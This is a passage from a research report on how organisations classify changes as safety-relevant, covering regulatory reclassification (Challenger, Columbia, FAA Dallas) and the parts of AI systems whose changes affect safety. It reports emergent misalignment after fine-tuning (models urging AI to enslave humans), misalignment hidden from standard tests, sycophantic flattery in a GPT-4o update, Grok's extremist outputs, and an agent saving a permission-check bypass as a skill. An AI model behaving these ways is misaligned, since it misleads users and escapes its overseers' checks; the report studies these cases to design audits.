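All of these approaches assume that somebody makes a change. But an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by using tools with little supervision, can alter its behaviour as it accumulates memories and reacts to feedback, without anyone updating it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines when such adaptation goes beyond what the provider anticipated and becomes a substantial modification. It found that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on this as of early 2026, and it concludes that a high-risk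 agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* reported in June 2026 that the office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification.

American regulators have gone somewhat further with automatic learning. The FDA's December 2024 text on change plans covered software that updates its own model as well as software that people update by hand, so a manufacturer could set limits in advance on what the software may learn. Generative AI is harder to fit into such a plan. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use it. According to Mondaq's summary of the discussion paper, *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), these devices can change through their prompts, guardrails or information sources as well as their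 underlying model. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

By the time monitoring finds a problem, patients may already have been exposed to it, so monitoring is a poor substitute for review where a single failure could be catastrophic. However, it does not depend on anyone reporting a change. A provider could rerun the original assessment tests on a schedule and treat any result outside the assessed range as a safety-relevant change, whether the cause was an engineer, a supplier or the system's own memory.

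## How reclassification after the fact can hide drift

Retroactive reclassification means moving a part, event or threshold to another category after the fact, without any physical or technical change to it. For example, a plant's managers might decide that a group of valves no longer belongs in the strict category, or that last month's incident was only a maintenance matter. Repeated often enough, this produces scope drift, in which the category's boundary moves gradually and the same label comes to cover less, or something different.

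Some legitimate practices look much the same from outside:

- Correcting an error. The item never met the criteria for its old category. The organisation can point to the criterion it misapplied, and normally corrects its old records too.
- Granting a recorded waiver. The item keeps its category, and a named person accepts in writing that it breaks a rule. Anyone who reads the record can still see the shortfall.
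- Regrading on new evidence, as American reactor operators may do under a method that the NRC has approved.

### How the figures improve

Suppose a company has 200 safety-critical items and 20 of them are overdue for inspection. Its managers move 60 items out of the category, including 15 of the overdue ones.

| | Items | Overdue | Share overdue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category before the change | 200 | 20 | 10% |
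| Items moved out | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| Category after the change | 140 | 5 | 3.6% |

The overdue rate falls by almost two thirds because 15 of the 20 overdue items no longer count as safety-relevant. Nobody has inspected anything, so all 20 are still overdue.

The overdue rate fell because the items removed were more often overdue than those that stayed. If the managers had picked 60 items at random, they would probably have removed about six overdue ones, leaving 14 in 140, which is still 10%. An auditor can check for this effect by comparing the overdue rate among the items removed (15 of 60, or 25%) with the rate among those that stayed (5 of 140, or 3.6%). A large gap isn't proof of bad faith. Maintenance staff who are short of time tend to postpone the least important jobs, so honestly removing unimportant items would also remove many overdue ones. The company can calculate last year's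 rate for the same 140 items, and if five were overdue then too, nothing has improved.

The effect is simpler with event counts. Suppose a site has 30 leaks in each of two years, but files 12 of the second year's leaks as "maintenance findings". Its reported leaks fall by 40%. Adding the neighbouring categories together would reveal this, unless the site had left some leaks unrecorded.

Raising a threshold can also hide drift, without anyone changing a record. Suppose a site must report any pump that vibrates at more than 5 millimetres per second, and its five pumps measure 4, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 8. It must report four of them, but only one if it raises the limit to 7. A site that raises the limit whenever the readings rise can report no problems for years while its pumps wear out. AI developers who set their own capability thresholds could do something similar. An outsider would need the raw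 readings to notice.

### The Challenger booster joint

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how NASA had classified the joint over the previous five years.

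In November 1980 NASA gave the joint a criticality rating of 1R. The 1 meant that its failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and the R meant that it had a backup, the second ring. The same entry in NASA's list of critical items included a warning that the backup might not work, because the joint flexed open as pressure rose in the rocket, and past about 40% of the maximum pressure nobody knew whether the second ring would seal. After more tests in 1982, managers at Marshall, the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, accepted that they could not count on the second ring, and on 17 December they changed the rating to 1.

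The joint's new rating was stricter and rested on good evidence, so the change in itself hid nothing. But shuttle rules required most systems to survive a single failure, and the joint officially no longer could. NASA headquarters waived the rule on 28 March 1983, a week before the next flight. According to the Presidential Commission, the shuttle programme's manager, Glynn Lunney, had approved the new rating on the basis of a telephone conversation with the booster project's manager, Lawrence Mulloy. Lunney had written agreement from some NASA offices but did not convene the board that controlled the programme's requirements. Two officials said that NASA had approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead, while Michael Weeks, who signed it, denied any connection.

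The new rating changed little in practice. Lunney told the commission he had assumed the second ring would work most of the time. Documents tracking damage to the rings still listed the joint as 1R long afterwards. In February 1985, a briefing for NASA's most senior review gave "redundancy" as a reason for accepting the damage, more than two years after NASA had officially decided the joint had no reliable backup.

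The amount of damage that counted as acceptable also changed. The designers had expected none. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found a ring eroded by 0.053 inches. Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, later calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and showed in a laboratory that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%. On a flight in April 1985, a ring in a different joint, at the booster's nozzle, lost 0.171 inches and never sealed.

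Marshall responded with a launch constraint, meant to stop flights until someone had solved the problem or justified flying with it. Mulloy waived it for every flight that followed. The constraint covered the nozzle joint, and Marshall's report on the type of joint that later failed listed no such constraint.

The clearest case of retroactive reclassification began in December 1985, when Thiokol asked NASA to close its O-ring problem reports although its own engineers were still looking for a fix. One of those engineers, Brian Russell, had written out 17 reasons for closing the reports. When the commission asked why he had wanted them closed, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." He understood that Marshall's director of engineering wanted to clear problems that had been open for six months or more. On 23 January 1986, five days before the Challenger launch, staff marked the reports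 as closed. Mulloy said that the closure was a mistake and that he had rejected the request.

Whether or not closing the report was a mistake, it left the quality official who normally reminded the booster reviews of open problems with nothing to raise. An open report might not have stopped the launch, since Mulloy had waived the constraint every time before. But someone would have had to waive it again, and the record would have named that person.

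The commission also criticised a more general rule, under which NASA continued to track only anomalies that were "outside the data base" of earlier flights. Damage could therefore stop counting as a problem once it had happened before, without anyone deciding to reclassify it.

### The foam strikes before Columbia

The shuttle's external fuel tank was coated in insulating foam. The design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew, but it shed foam on most flights. Some of the largest pieces came from the bipod ramp, a block of foam near where the tank joined the orbiter, which carried the crew. In January 2003, a piece from this ramp hit the orbiter Columbia during the launch of STS-107. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, and its crew of seven died.

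According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), when NASA declared a problem an "In-Flight Anomaly", a particular part of the agency had to solve it before the next launch or prove that it was harmless. NASA declared one for the first known loss of ramp foam, in 1983, but closed the case after repairing the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles, and the paperwork did not mention fixing the foam. In 1992, two offices closed their reports on a single foam loss with different labels. One called it an "accepted flight risk", which NASA defined as a known threat that the agency was willing to tolerate. The other said it was not a safety issue, which meant there was no threat.

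In October 2002 flight STS-112 lost a piece of ramp foam about 4 by 5 by 12 inches, which gouged the insulation on one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an In-Flight Anomaly. The board in charge of the programme's requirements decided against it and instead gave the tank's managers an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix. Their response was due on 5 December, after the next scheduled launch, and the deadline later slipped until after STS-107 as well. Programme rules did not require launch reviews to discuss open actions, and the documents for the STS-107 review contain no discussion of the STS-112 foam.

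Managers put the new event in a lighter category than NASA had used for every earlier ramp loss it knew about, and left the labels on the old events unchanged. An auditor would find this harder to spot than an altered record, because each entry looks complete unless someone compares it with entries from ten years before. The investigators thought the schedule had probably influenced the decision. A long delay would have kept a space station crew in orbit past its 180-day limit and put at risk a station milestone set for February 2004.

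NASA's safety office also told the launch review after STS-112 that there was a 99% chance of no foam coming off the same area. It counted only the 61 flights since the previous known loss, which left out the three earlier losses. It also treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to shed foam, though nobody had ever seen the right one do so. One loss in 61 flights is 1.6%, and counting two ramps per flight halves that to 0.8%. The investigators looked only at flights with usable pictures of the left ramp and found seven losses in 72, or about 10%. The safety office could not have reached that figure, because it includes Columbia's last flight and two losses that NASA had missed. But the four losses known at the time, over about 110 flights, would have given a rate of nearly 4%.

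At the same review, managers agreed to call the foam an "accepted risk" rather than "not a safety-of-flight issue". As with the booster joint, this made the label stricter without changing the hardware.

### Controller errors at Dallas-Fort Worth

Air traffic controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, generally 3 miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically near an airport. When two aircraft get too close, the FAA records an "operational error" if a controller caused it and a "pilot deviation" if the pilot did.

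The Transportation Department's inspector general had already investigated the radar control facility at Dallas-Fort Worth once. In 2005 he reported that for years its supervisors had taken controllers' word about possible errors instead of replaying the radar data. The facility then began to investigate properly, but whistleblowers complained that managers were now recording the results under the wrong headings. Scovel (2008), in *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON*, confirmed this. Between November 2005 and July 2007, managers misclassified 62 events:

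- 39 went down as pilot deviations;
- 23 went down as "non-events", meaning that the aircraft had kept the required distance.

Of the misclassified events, 52 were operational errors and 10 were incursions into another controller's airspace without proper coordination. Fifteen of the 52 errors belonged in the two most serious categories. At least three pilots received letters of warning or correction because of the misclassified events.

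Scovel concluded that the managers had done this intentionally. They often picked data from whichever radar sensor showed the aircraft farther apart, instead of the one the controller had been watching, and they ignored FAA investigators who told them that some events were obvious controller errors. Between March and July 2007, 8 of the facility's 32 pilot deviations (25%) should have been classified as operational errors. At comparable facilities, 14 of 533 (about 3%) should have been.

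The reason for the misclassification is less certain. The Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that had forwarded the whistleblowers' complaints, said managers misclassified events to record fewer controller errors. Scovel said he could not establish a specific motive. He found no FAA policy of hiding errors, and thought the agency's bonus scheme was an unlikely cause because one facility could barely affect the national targets. But in August 2007 the facility won a regional award based partly on its number of operational errors.

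According to a follow-up audit, *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (Dobbs, 2009), the FAA rated controller errors by severity and had a target for reducing the worst ones. It did neither for pilot deviations in the air, although about a third of those in 2007 would have counted as serious on the same scale. A controller error reclassified as a pilot deviation therefore dropped out of the figures the FAA was trying to improve.

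Dobbs also found that the problem was not widespread. Auditors examined 372 events from 13 other facilities and found only three wrongly classified. Ordinary oversight had missed the problem at Dallas, though. The FAA had audited the facility in March 2007, four months before the investigation began, and called its review process "commendable". The FAA later stopped telling facilities in advance when it would check their monthly radar audits. Those audits had turned up no operational errors in the six months before the new procedures, but turned up ten in the first three months afterwards.

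### The Starliner flight

Reclassification after the fact can also make a record look worse. On 19 February 2026 NASA reclassified the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule as a "Type A mishap", the agency's most serious accident category. *'We almost did have a really terrible day.'* lists the Challenger and Columbia disasters in the same category.

In June 2024 the capsule lost the ability to manoeuvre properly while docking with the International Space Station. The crew regained control and nobody was hurt. Free Press Journal's *'Type A Mishap'* recounts that NASA brought the capsule back empty that September, and that its two astronauts, who had expected to be away for two weeks at most, came home on another spacecraft in March 2025. An investigation team worked from February to November 2025.

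NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency should have declared a serious mishap from the start. He blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing in the programme and flights on schedule (ClickOrlando, 2026). NASA has since planned further test flights, but Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026) reports that astronauts will not fly on Starliner again until 2028 because the capsule needs more safety redesigns.

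Isaacman took office in December 2025 and, according to Live Science's *Bungled Boeing Starliner mission was the highest order of mishap*, was not at NASA during the flight. He therefore had no part in the original decision, but a new agency head risks little by criticising a predecessor, so a move to a stricter category isn't necessarily honest. The long investigation behind this reclassification is better evidence that it was. Even so, for 20 months any count of NASA's most serious mishaps would have left Starliner out.

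### Two explanations of drift

The Columbia investigators used the sociologist Diane Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance" to describe the acceptance of events that are not supposed to happen. Vaughan had studied the Challenger decisions and concluded that managers had not knowingly broken the rules. Each time a shuttle came back safely with damaged O-rings, engineers took the flight as evidence that such damage was acceptable. They followed the official procedures throughout, and the range of what they considered normal widened a little each time.

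Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, put more weight on cost and effort. In his model, an organisation works within three boundaries, beyond which it goes bankrupt, overloads its staff or has an accident. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy and staff look for easier ways to work, so everyday practice drifts towards the accident boundary. People notice costs and workload every day, but they may not know where the accident boundary is until they cross it.

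If Vaughan is right, people will believe the labels they use. An auditor should find written reasons for each change, many of them citing earlier cases, and the same words will gradually cover more. Rasmussen's model, by contrast, suggests that labels in many places will move towards whatever saves money or work, most of all when schedules are tight, without anyone organising it.

The O-ring record mostly fits Vaughan's account, since the paperwork was extensive and managers seem to have believed in the backup ring. The request to close old problem reports looks more like the pressure to save work that Rasmussen describes. The STS-112 decision fits both accounts. The Dallas case fits neither very well. FAA investigators had told the managers there that their labels were wrong, so it is hard to see them as sincere. And if general pressure were enough to explain the mislabeling, auditors should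 have found more of it at other facilities.

### The problem of hindsight

Critics of such accounts object that hindsight makes ordinary judgement look like drift. After an accident, investigators trace one chain of decisions backwards, and every compromise looks like a step towards disaster. But large organisations grant waivers and close reports all the time, and most of those decisions don't lead to accidents. Weeks told the Challenger commission that people in the programme had regarded the boosters as one of their smallest worries.

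The Columbia investigators nearly made this kind of mistake. Five of the seven known losses of ramp foam had happened on Columbia, and at first NASA seemed to have overlooked an obvious pattern. Then the investigators noticed that Columbia had carried a suitable camera earlier than most of the other orbiters. They had pictures of the ramp from 26 of Columbia's 28 missions but only 14 of Discovery's 30, so the pattern probably came from the difference in camera coverage.

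The objection is weaker where people had the evidence, or a warning, at the time. NASA's photo analysts recommended the stricter category for STS-112 before Columbia flew. On the night before Challenger's launch, managers looked at the temperatures of flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern, because they had left out the flights without damage. The full flight record, which already existed that night, showed damage on only 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, but on all 4 flights at 63°F or colder. Challenger's joint was at about 31°F.

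Dallas is the best answer to the objection because investigators did not go there in response to an accident. The airport had not had a serious one in more than ten years. The investigators also compared the facility with others, which the shuttle inquiries could not do. But Dallas shows only that managers sometimes relabel events to improve a record, not how often relabelling leads to an accident. Measuring that would require collecting the cases that ended harmlessly, which organisations have little reason to publish.

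### Five questions about a reclassification

An auditor usually can't find out what managers were thinking, but can ask five questions about what they did. The auditor should consider the answers together, because an honest change can look bad on one or two questions.

1. **What new evidence was there?** The organisation should be able to name a test, analysis or event that it didn't have when it chose the old category. A run of flights without an accident is weak evidence if the problem keeps recurring. When NASA gave the STS-112 foam loss a lighter category, it still did not know the cause.
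2. **Who decided?** At Dallas, the manager who checked the classifications reported to the people whose record depended on them. Scovel recommended taking this job away from all such facilities, and the FAA planned to give it to an independent office. If the deciding manager benefits from the change, someone who doesn't benefit should review it.
3. **When did it happen, relative to a deadline or a failure?** A change made days before a launch, an audit or a reporting date needs better evidence than one made at a routine review. Timing alone proves little, because people also look hardest at their records just before a deadline, and a change soon after a failure may mean that the organisation has learned something.
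4. **Do changes run in both directions?** Honest reviews usually find some items that deserve stricter treatment, as the regrading of American reactor parts did. If 60 items leave a category and none enter, the auditor should ask whether anyone looked for items to add. The answer may be innocent if the original category was far too wide.
5. **Did the organisation restate its past figures?** The company with 200 items could report that 3.6% of its new list is overdue, that 10% of its old list still is, and what last year's figure would have been on the new list. It already has the data, so this costs very little. If it publishes only the 3.6%, the auditor should ask for the list of 60 items that left and check when someone last inspected them.

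## Which parts of an AI system can change its safety

An auditor needs a list of the parts of an AI system before questioning how its developer classifies them. Most AI products have the eight kinds of parts below, and the purpose and consequence tests often give different results for them.

| Part | Meant to prevent or limit harm? | How a change could cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Partly, since they hold the model's trained refusals | Any behaviour can change |
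| Training data | Some of it, such as examples of refusals | Bad examples can affect answers on other subjects |
| Reward signals and graders | Some of them | The model learns whatever scores well |
| System prompt | Partly | One line can change the answers every user gets |
| Tools and surrounding code | Mostly not | They can take harmful actions or feed the model bad instructions |
| Input and output filters | Yes | Harmful requests or answers get through |
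| Monitoring | Yes | Problems last longer before anyone notices |
| Serving settings, such as compression | No | Refusals can weaken |

Only the filters and the monitoring exist mainly for safety. Like the flow alarm at the chemical plant, they matter when something else has already gone wrong. Compression and most tools have no safety purpose, but they pass the consequence test. The other parts serve both safety and other purposes. For example, the same parameters hold a model's knowledge of chemistry and its tendency to refuse to help with poisons.

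### Fine-tuning on insecure code

The best-known evidence that a narrow change can have broad effects is in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), in which Betley, Warncke and colleagues follow up a result they first released in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment or warning.

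The model learned the task and wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. But 20% of its answers to a selected set of ordinary questions unrelated to programming were also misaligned. Some gave violent advice, and others claimed that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The team calls this effect emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

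The team also trained three kinds of comparison model: one on secure code, one on data that taught it to comply with harmful requests, and one on the same insecure code, but with users explicitly asking for it, for example for teaching. None became broadly misaligned in the same way. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the misalignment, and the team hypothesizes that the misaligned model picked up the apparent intent behind the answers.

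The secure-code model matters most for classification because its training was very similar to that of the insecure-code model, so a rule based on the size of a change could not have distinguished them. A standard misuse test might not have distinguished them either, because the insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests.

Few companies would train a product on unlabelled insecure code, but training on more ordinary mistakes can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, with answers that were either obviously or subtly wrong. All the wrong-advice sets caused broad misalignment, and the subtle errors caused slightly more than the obvious ones. A company that bought a batch of careless medical answers could cause the problem by accident, and a reviewer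 skimming the batch would probably miss the subtle errors. However, most of the data in such experiments came at least partly from language models. Betley and colleagues mention one test with wrong answers written by people, which produced both misalignment and incoherence.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (May 2026) reports that alignment scores fell after training on insecure code in all four model families tested. For the two Qwen models, the larger with 397 billion parameters, the researchers trained only a small add-on and left the original weights unchanged.

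*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes a repeat of the GPT-4o experiment in which deception rose by 23.1 percentage points. It also cites a study that found no misalignment after training Qwen3-32B on insecure code. Betley and colleagues cite another team that did find misalignment in Qwen3-32B, apparently using different data, so finding none with one data set is little reassurance about another. Models that started out better aligned also tended to deteriorate more (a correlation of −0.60), though they may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning in general. A good score before a change therefore doesn't justify skipping the test afterwards.

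### A million times below the threshold

The insecure-code fine-tune used far less computing power than the European Commission's one-third threshold for modified models. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of training text. The model is the same size in the original training and the fine-tune, so the ratio of their compute depends only on the amount of text. Suppose each example is 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and the original model was trained on 10 trillion tokens.

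- Fine-tuning: 6,000 × 500 = 3 million tokens
- One third of the original training: about 3.3 trillion tokens
- Ratio: about 1.1 million to one

Both assumptions are guesses, but even if the result is wrong by a factor of 100, the fine-tune would still have to be about 11,000 times larger to reach the threshold.

### Faults that pass the usual test

A developer who discovered emergent misalignment would probably try to train it away. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers tried this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Misalignment on the standard questions fell to 0.1%, and the model did about as well as the original on a test of truthfulness. When the researchers added a system prompt about coding, substantial misalignment returned on two of the eight questions.

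The repaired model would pass the test that had exposed the fault, but a customer using the model as a coding assistant could bring the fault back with an ordinary system prompt. To find the fault, the developer would have to test the model in settings that resemble the bad training data, which requires a record of those data.

Even a complete copy of the training data may not show whether it will make a model less safe. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had this teacher model generate lists of numbers. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1, the student, on the rest. About 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate for students of aligned teachers. In another test,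 the teacher wrote solutions to school maths problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment. The student's rate of misaligned answers was then about 8%, against less than 1% for the comparison models.

In related experiments on harmless traits, such as a preference for owls, the trait passed from teacher to student only when both came from the same base model or closely matched ones. That limits the danger from data bought elsewhere. But developers often train a new version of a model on text from an earlier version, and the two are likely to match closely. Someone inspecting the lists would see only numbers, so the developer also needs to record which model produced them.

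### Reward signals and the GPT-4o update

In reinforcement learning, a reward signal is the score that makes some answers more likely in future, and a grader is whatever produces the score. Some signals reward safe answers, while others reward correct or popular ones and have no safety purpose.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy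 in check".

The main signal had therefore been protective, and the team recognised its importance only after weakening it. The chemical plant's night rounds were similar, since the alarm's low grade depended on them. The thumbs signal fails the purpose test because OpenAI added it to learn what users liked. It passes the consequence test, though the account gives no figures for how much each change contributed.

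OpenAI did test the combined model before launch, but the checks that might have caught the problem either didn't exist or couldn't stop the release:

- The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.
- OpenAI had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block launches.
- No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it.
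- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, because the other test results were good and the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely. In effect, it moved a group of existing concerns into a stricter category on the basis of new evidence.

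Graders can also change while the model stays the same. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) calls a change in the criteria for judging updates "evaluator drift". If a developer revises a grader using answers it picked earlier, its blind spots may grow with each round. Scores could rise throughout, much as the overdue rate fell in the earlier example when managers moved items out of the category.

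### The Grok incidents

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. In February 2025, users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that an xAI executive blamed a recently hired employee and said the company had removed the instruction once people pointed it out.

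On 14 May an employee changed the prompt again to make Grok give a particular answer on a political topic. Grok then kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa (Newsday, 2025). According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI said that the change had bypassed its review process for prompts. The company had therefore already classified prompt changes as needing review, which was reasonable, but one person could bypass that review. Afterwards xAI promised more checks and began publishing Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could review every change (IT-Online).

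The July incident began in the code around the model. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated a program that prepared material for Grok, and the update added instructions that the company had stopped using. Over the next day, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

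xAI then experimented with the instructions to find out which ones were responsible. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes the three lines it identified. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The other two were about style: match the tone of the post, and reply like a human and "keep it engaging". A reviewer applying the purpose test would probably have passed both style lines without a safety check. On X, however, matching the tone of a post can mean matching the tone of an extremist.

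In August, xAI told members of Congress that the incident had involved no changes to Grok's parameters, training data or fine-tuning, according to Jewish Insider. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI had deliberately changed the system prompt just before the incident, telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. The Decoder gives a rival explanation, attributing the outburst to that instruction. The two explanations differ over which text triggered the outburst and whether anyone meant to add it, but in both, the trigger was outside the parameters.

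The parameters are still relevant. House members asked why observers shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected Grok's training data and weights. A model with firmer training might have ignored the instructions, so the instructions and the weights probably both contributed. xAI could truthfully say that it had not changed the model, but that does not show the model was safe regardless of what text it received.

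xAI also said that it carries out extensive evaluations before any update. In July, lawmakers asked in Senator Hickenlooper's office's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) what those tests were and whether the May change had followed a different process. The answer for July is awkward for any developer. If nobody knows that an update will change the bot's instructions, nobody will send it for the tests meant for such changes. An automatic comparison of the full text reaching the model before and after each code change would catch this without anyone having to classify the change correctly.

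### Tools that work as intended

A tool can also cause harm without malfunctioning. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and found the meme about "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said. Willison (2025) quotes xAI as saying that it had reduced both problems by adjusting the prompts. The danger came from giving a working search tool to a model that treated the results as facts about itself.

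Developers may also overlook an agent's memory, which the agent adds to during use. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that finds a way round a permission check, saves the method as a reusable skill and applies it to later tasks.

Under the car industry's main functional-safety standard, a part whose malfunction poses little enough risk gets no special safety requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm, 2026) examines one such part, the software that decides whether a road is suitable for hands-off driving. If it wrongly approves a road, drivers may take their hands off the wheel when they need to steer. The paper rates the possible injuries as severe even though nothing has broken, but it assumes that the remaining risk is unacceptable and does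 not measure it. A second car-industry standard covers hazards that arise without a fault, a gap that the AI Act's wording about "failure or malfunctioning" leaves open.

### Filters and monitoring

An input filter blocks dangerous requests, and an output filter blocks dangerous answers. After the July incident, xAI said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it. Such a filter passes both tests, so developers are unlikely to leave it off the list.

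Developers are more likely to miss changes to the things a safeguard depends on than changes to the safeguard itself. Suppose a filter looks for dangerous chemistry in English, and the developer releases a model that is much better at Swahili. The filter's code and settings haven't changed, but it now covers a smaller share of the dangerous answers the model can give, and its last test result applies only to its use with the old model. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence (2026)*, a survey of robot safety, makes the general point that evidence about one configuration cannot be presumed valid after a material change.

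Monitoring limits how long a problem lasts. OpenAI took about two days to recognise the sycophancy problem, even though it was watching closely after releasing an update. Reviewing fewer conversations can look like a routine saving, but it weakens monitoring. If a product has 20 harmful conversations a day and staff review a random 10% of all conversations, they will see about two harmful ones daily. If they review only 1%, they will see about one every five days and may take weeks to recognise a pattern.

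### Compression

Serving settings determine how a company runs a finished model. One common change is quantization, which stores each of the model's weights less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. The weights then take up about a quarter of the memory, and the model is cheaper to run. Engineers may well regard this as an infrastructure matter.

*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) compares five models at three levels of precision, using requests that break medical ethics. Two models refused substantially fewer of these requests at 4 bits. Meditron-7B, a medical model, went from refusing 10.2% to 7.3%, a relative fall of 28%. Qwen2.5-7B kept its medical knowledge better than any other model, losing only 1.7% on a set of exam questions, but it did not preserve its refusals as well. A company that checked only whether the compressed model still answered correctly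 could easily have missed the drop in refusals.

The choice of model mattered more than compression, since refusal rates at full precision ranged from 10.2% to 74.9% across models. The named models are small, and the largest commercial ones may respond differently to compression. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can strengthen refusals as well as weaken them, which would be a problem for a nurse asking a legitimate question about overdoses.

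Compression may also bring back information that developers thought they had removed. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites research in which compressed models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information they had been trained to "unlearn". *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists compression, harmless fine-tuning, hardware faults and random noise in the weights among the things that can weaken safety behaviour.

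### If everything is safety-relevant

Every part on the list passes some version of the consequence test. One objection is that if a line about tone and a compression setting are both safety-relevant, the label no longer helps reviewers decide what to examine. Reviewers with hundreds of changes a week will approve most of them unread, and will spend the same two minutes on a dangerous fine-tune as on a spelling correction. OpenAI's conclusion that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" could have this effect if a company took it literally, although OpenAI was mainly promising to tell users about subtle changes.

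The objection is right about uniform treatment, but a part can count as safety-relevant and still have a low grade. Reactor engineers grade parts with a risk model that AI developers lack. AI developers could grade parts more roughly, by how large an effect a change to the part could have and how likely someone is to notice before it does serious harm.

Grok's July instructions had a large effect, but the bot posts in public, so people noticed within hours. For changes like that, a gradual release and a fast way to undo them provide a lot of protection. The repaired GPT-4o misbehaved less often, but the standard questions didn't reveal the remaining misbehavior, so it needed more varied testing before anyone used it. A new product name in the system prompt is probably minor and easy to check, so a short automated test should be enough. Some parts, such as the billing page, can stay outside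 the safety-relevant category.

The setting also affects the grade. If xAI had used the July instructions in a private companion app, users might have kept receiving extremist replies for weeks without any outsider seeing them.

A more serious difficulty is that developers have to choose the grade before they know the effect. OpenAI expected its April update to be "fairly subtle". Predictions may improve. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers to them would be afterwards, but this is a research result about one kind of change. For now, it is safer to grade a change by the worst effect of past changes to the same part, and to require at least a quick check even when the team expects no effect.

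The cases above suggest a minimum for each part. Changes with large or hidden effects need more.

| Part | Typical change | Least check |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | A fine-tune or a new checkpoint | Rerun the safety tests, including on subjects outside the new training and in settings that resemble it |
| Training data | A new batch of examples | Record who or what produced it, and have an expert check a sample for subtle errors |
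| Reward signals and graders | A new score based on user ratings | Test the combined model for behaviour that the old signals discouraged, and score a fixed set of answers with the old and new graders |
| System prompt | A new line about tone | Require a second person's approval that the author cannot bypass, and run a short test with hostile users' posts |
| Tools and surrounding code | Web search, stored memories or an updated program | Compare the full text that reaches the model before and after, and list any new actions it can take |
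| Input and output filters | A different blocking threshold | Run a fixed set of harmful and harmless requests through the filter and the current model together |
| Monitoring | A smaller sample of conversations | Plant known bad cases and measure how long staff take to find them |
| Serving settings | Compression to 4 bits | Rerun the refusal tests on the compressed model, with some harmless requests included |

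## Which training runs, tests and internal uses count

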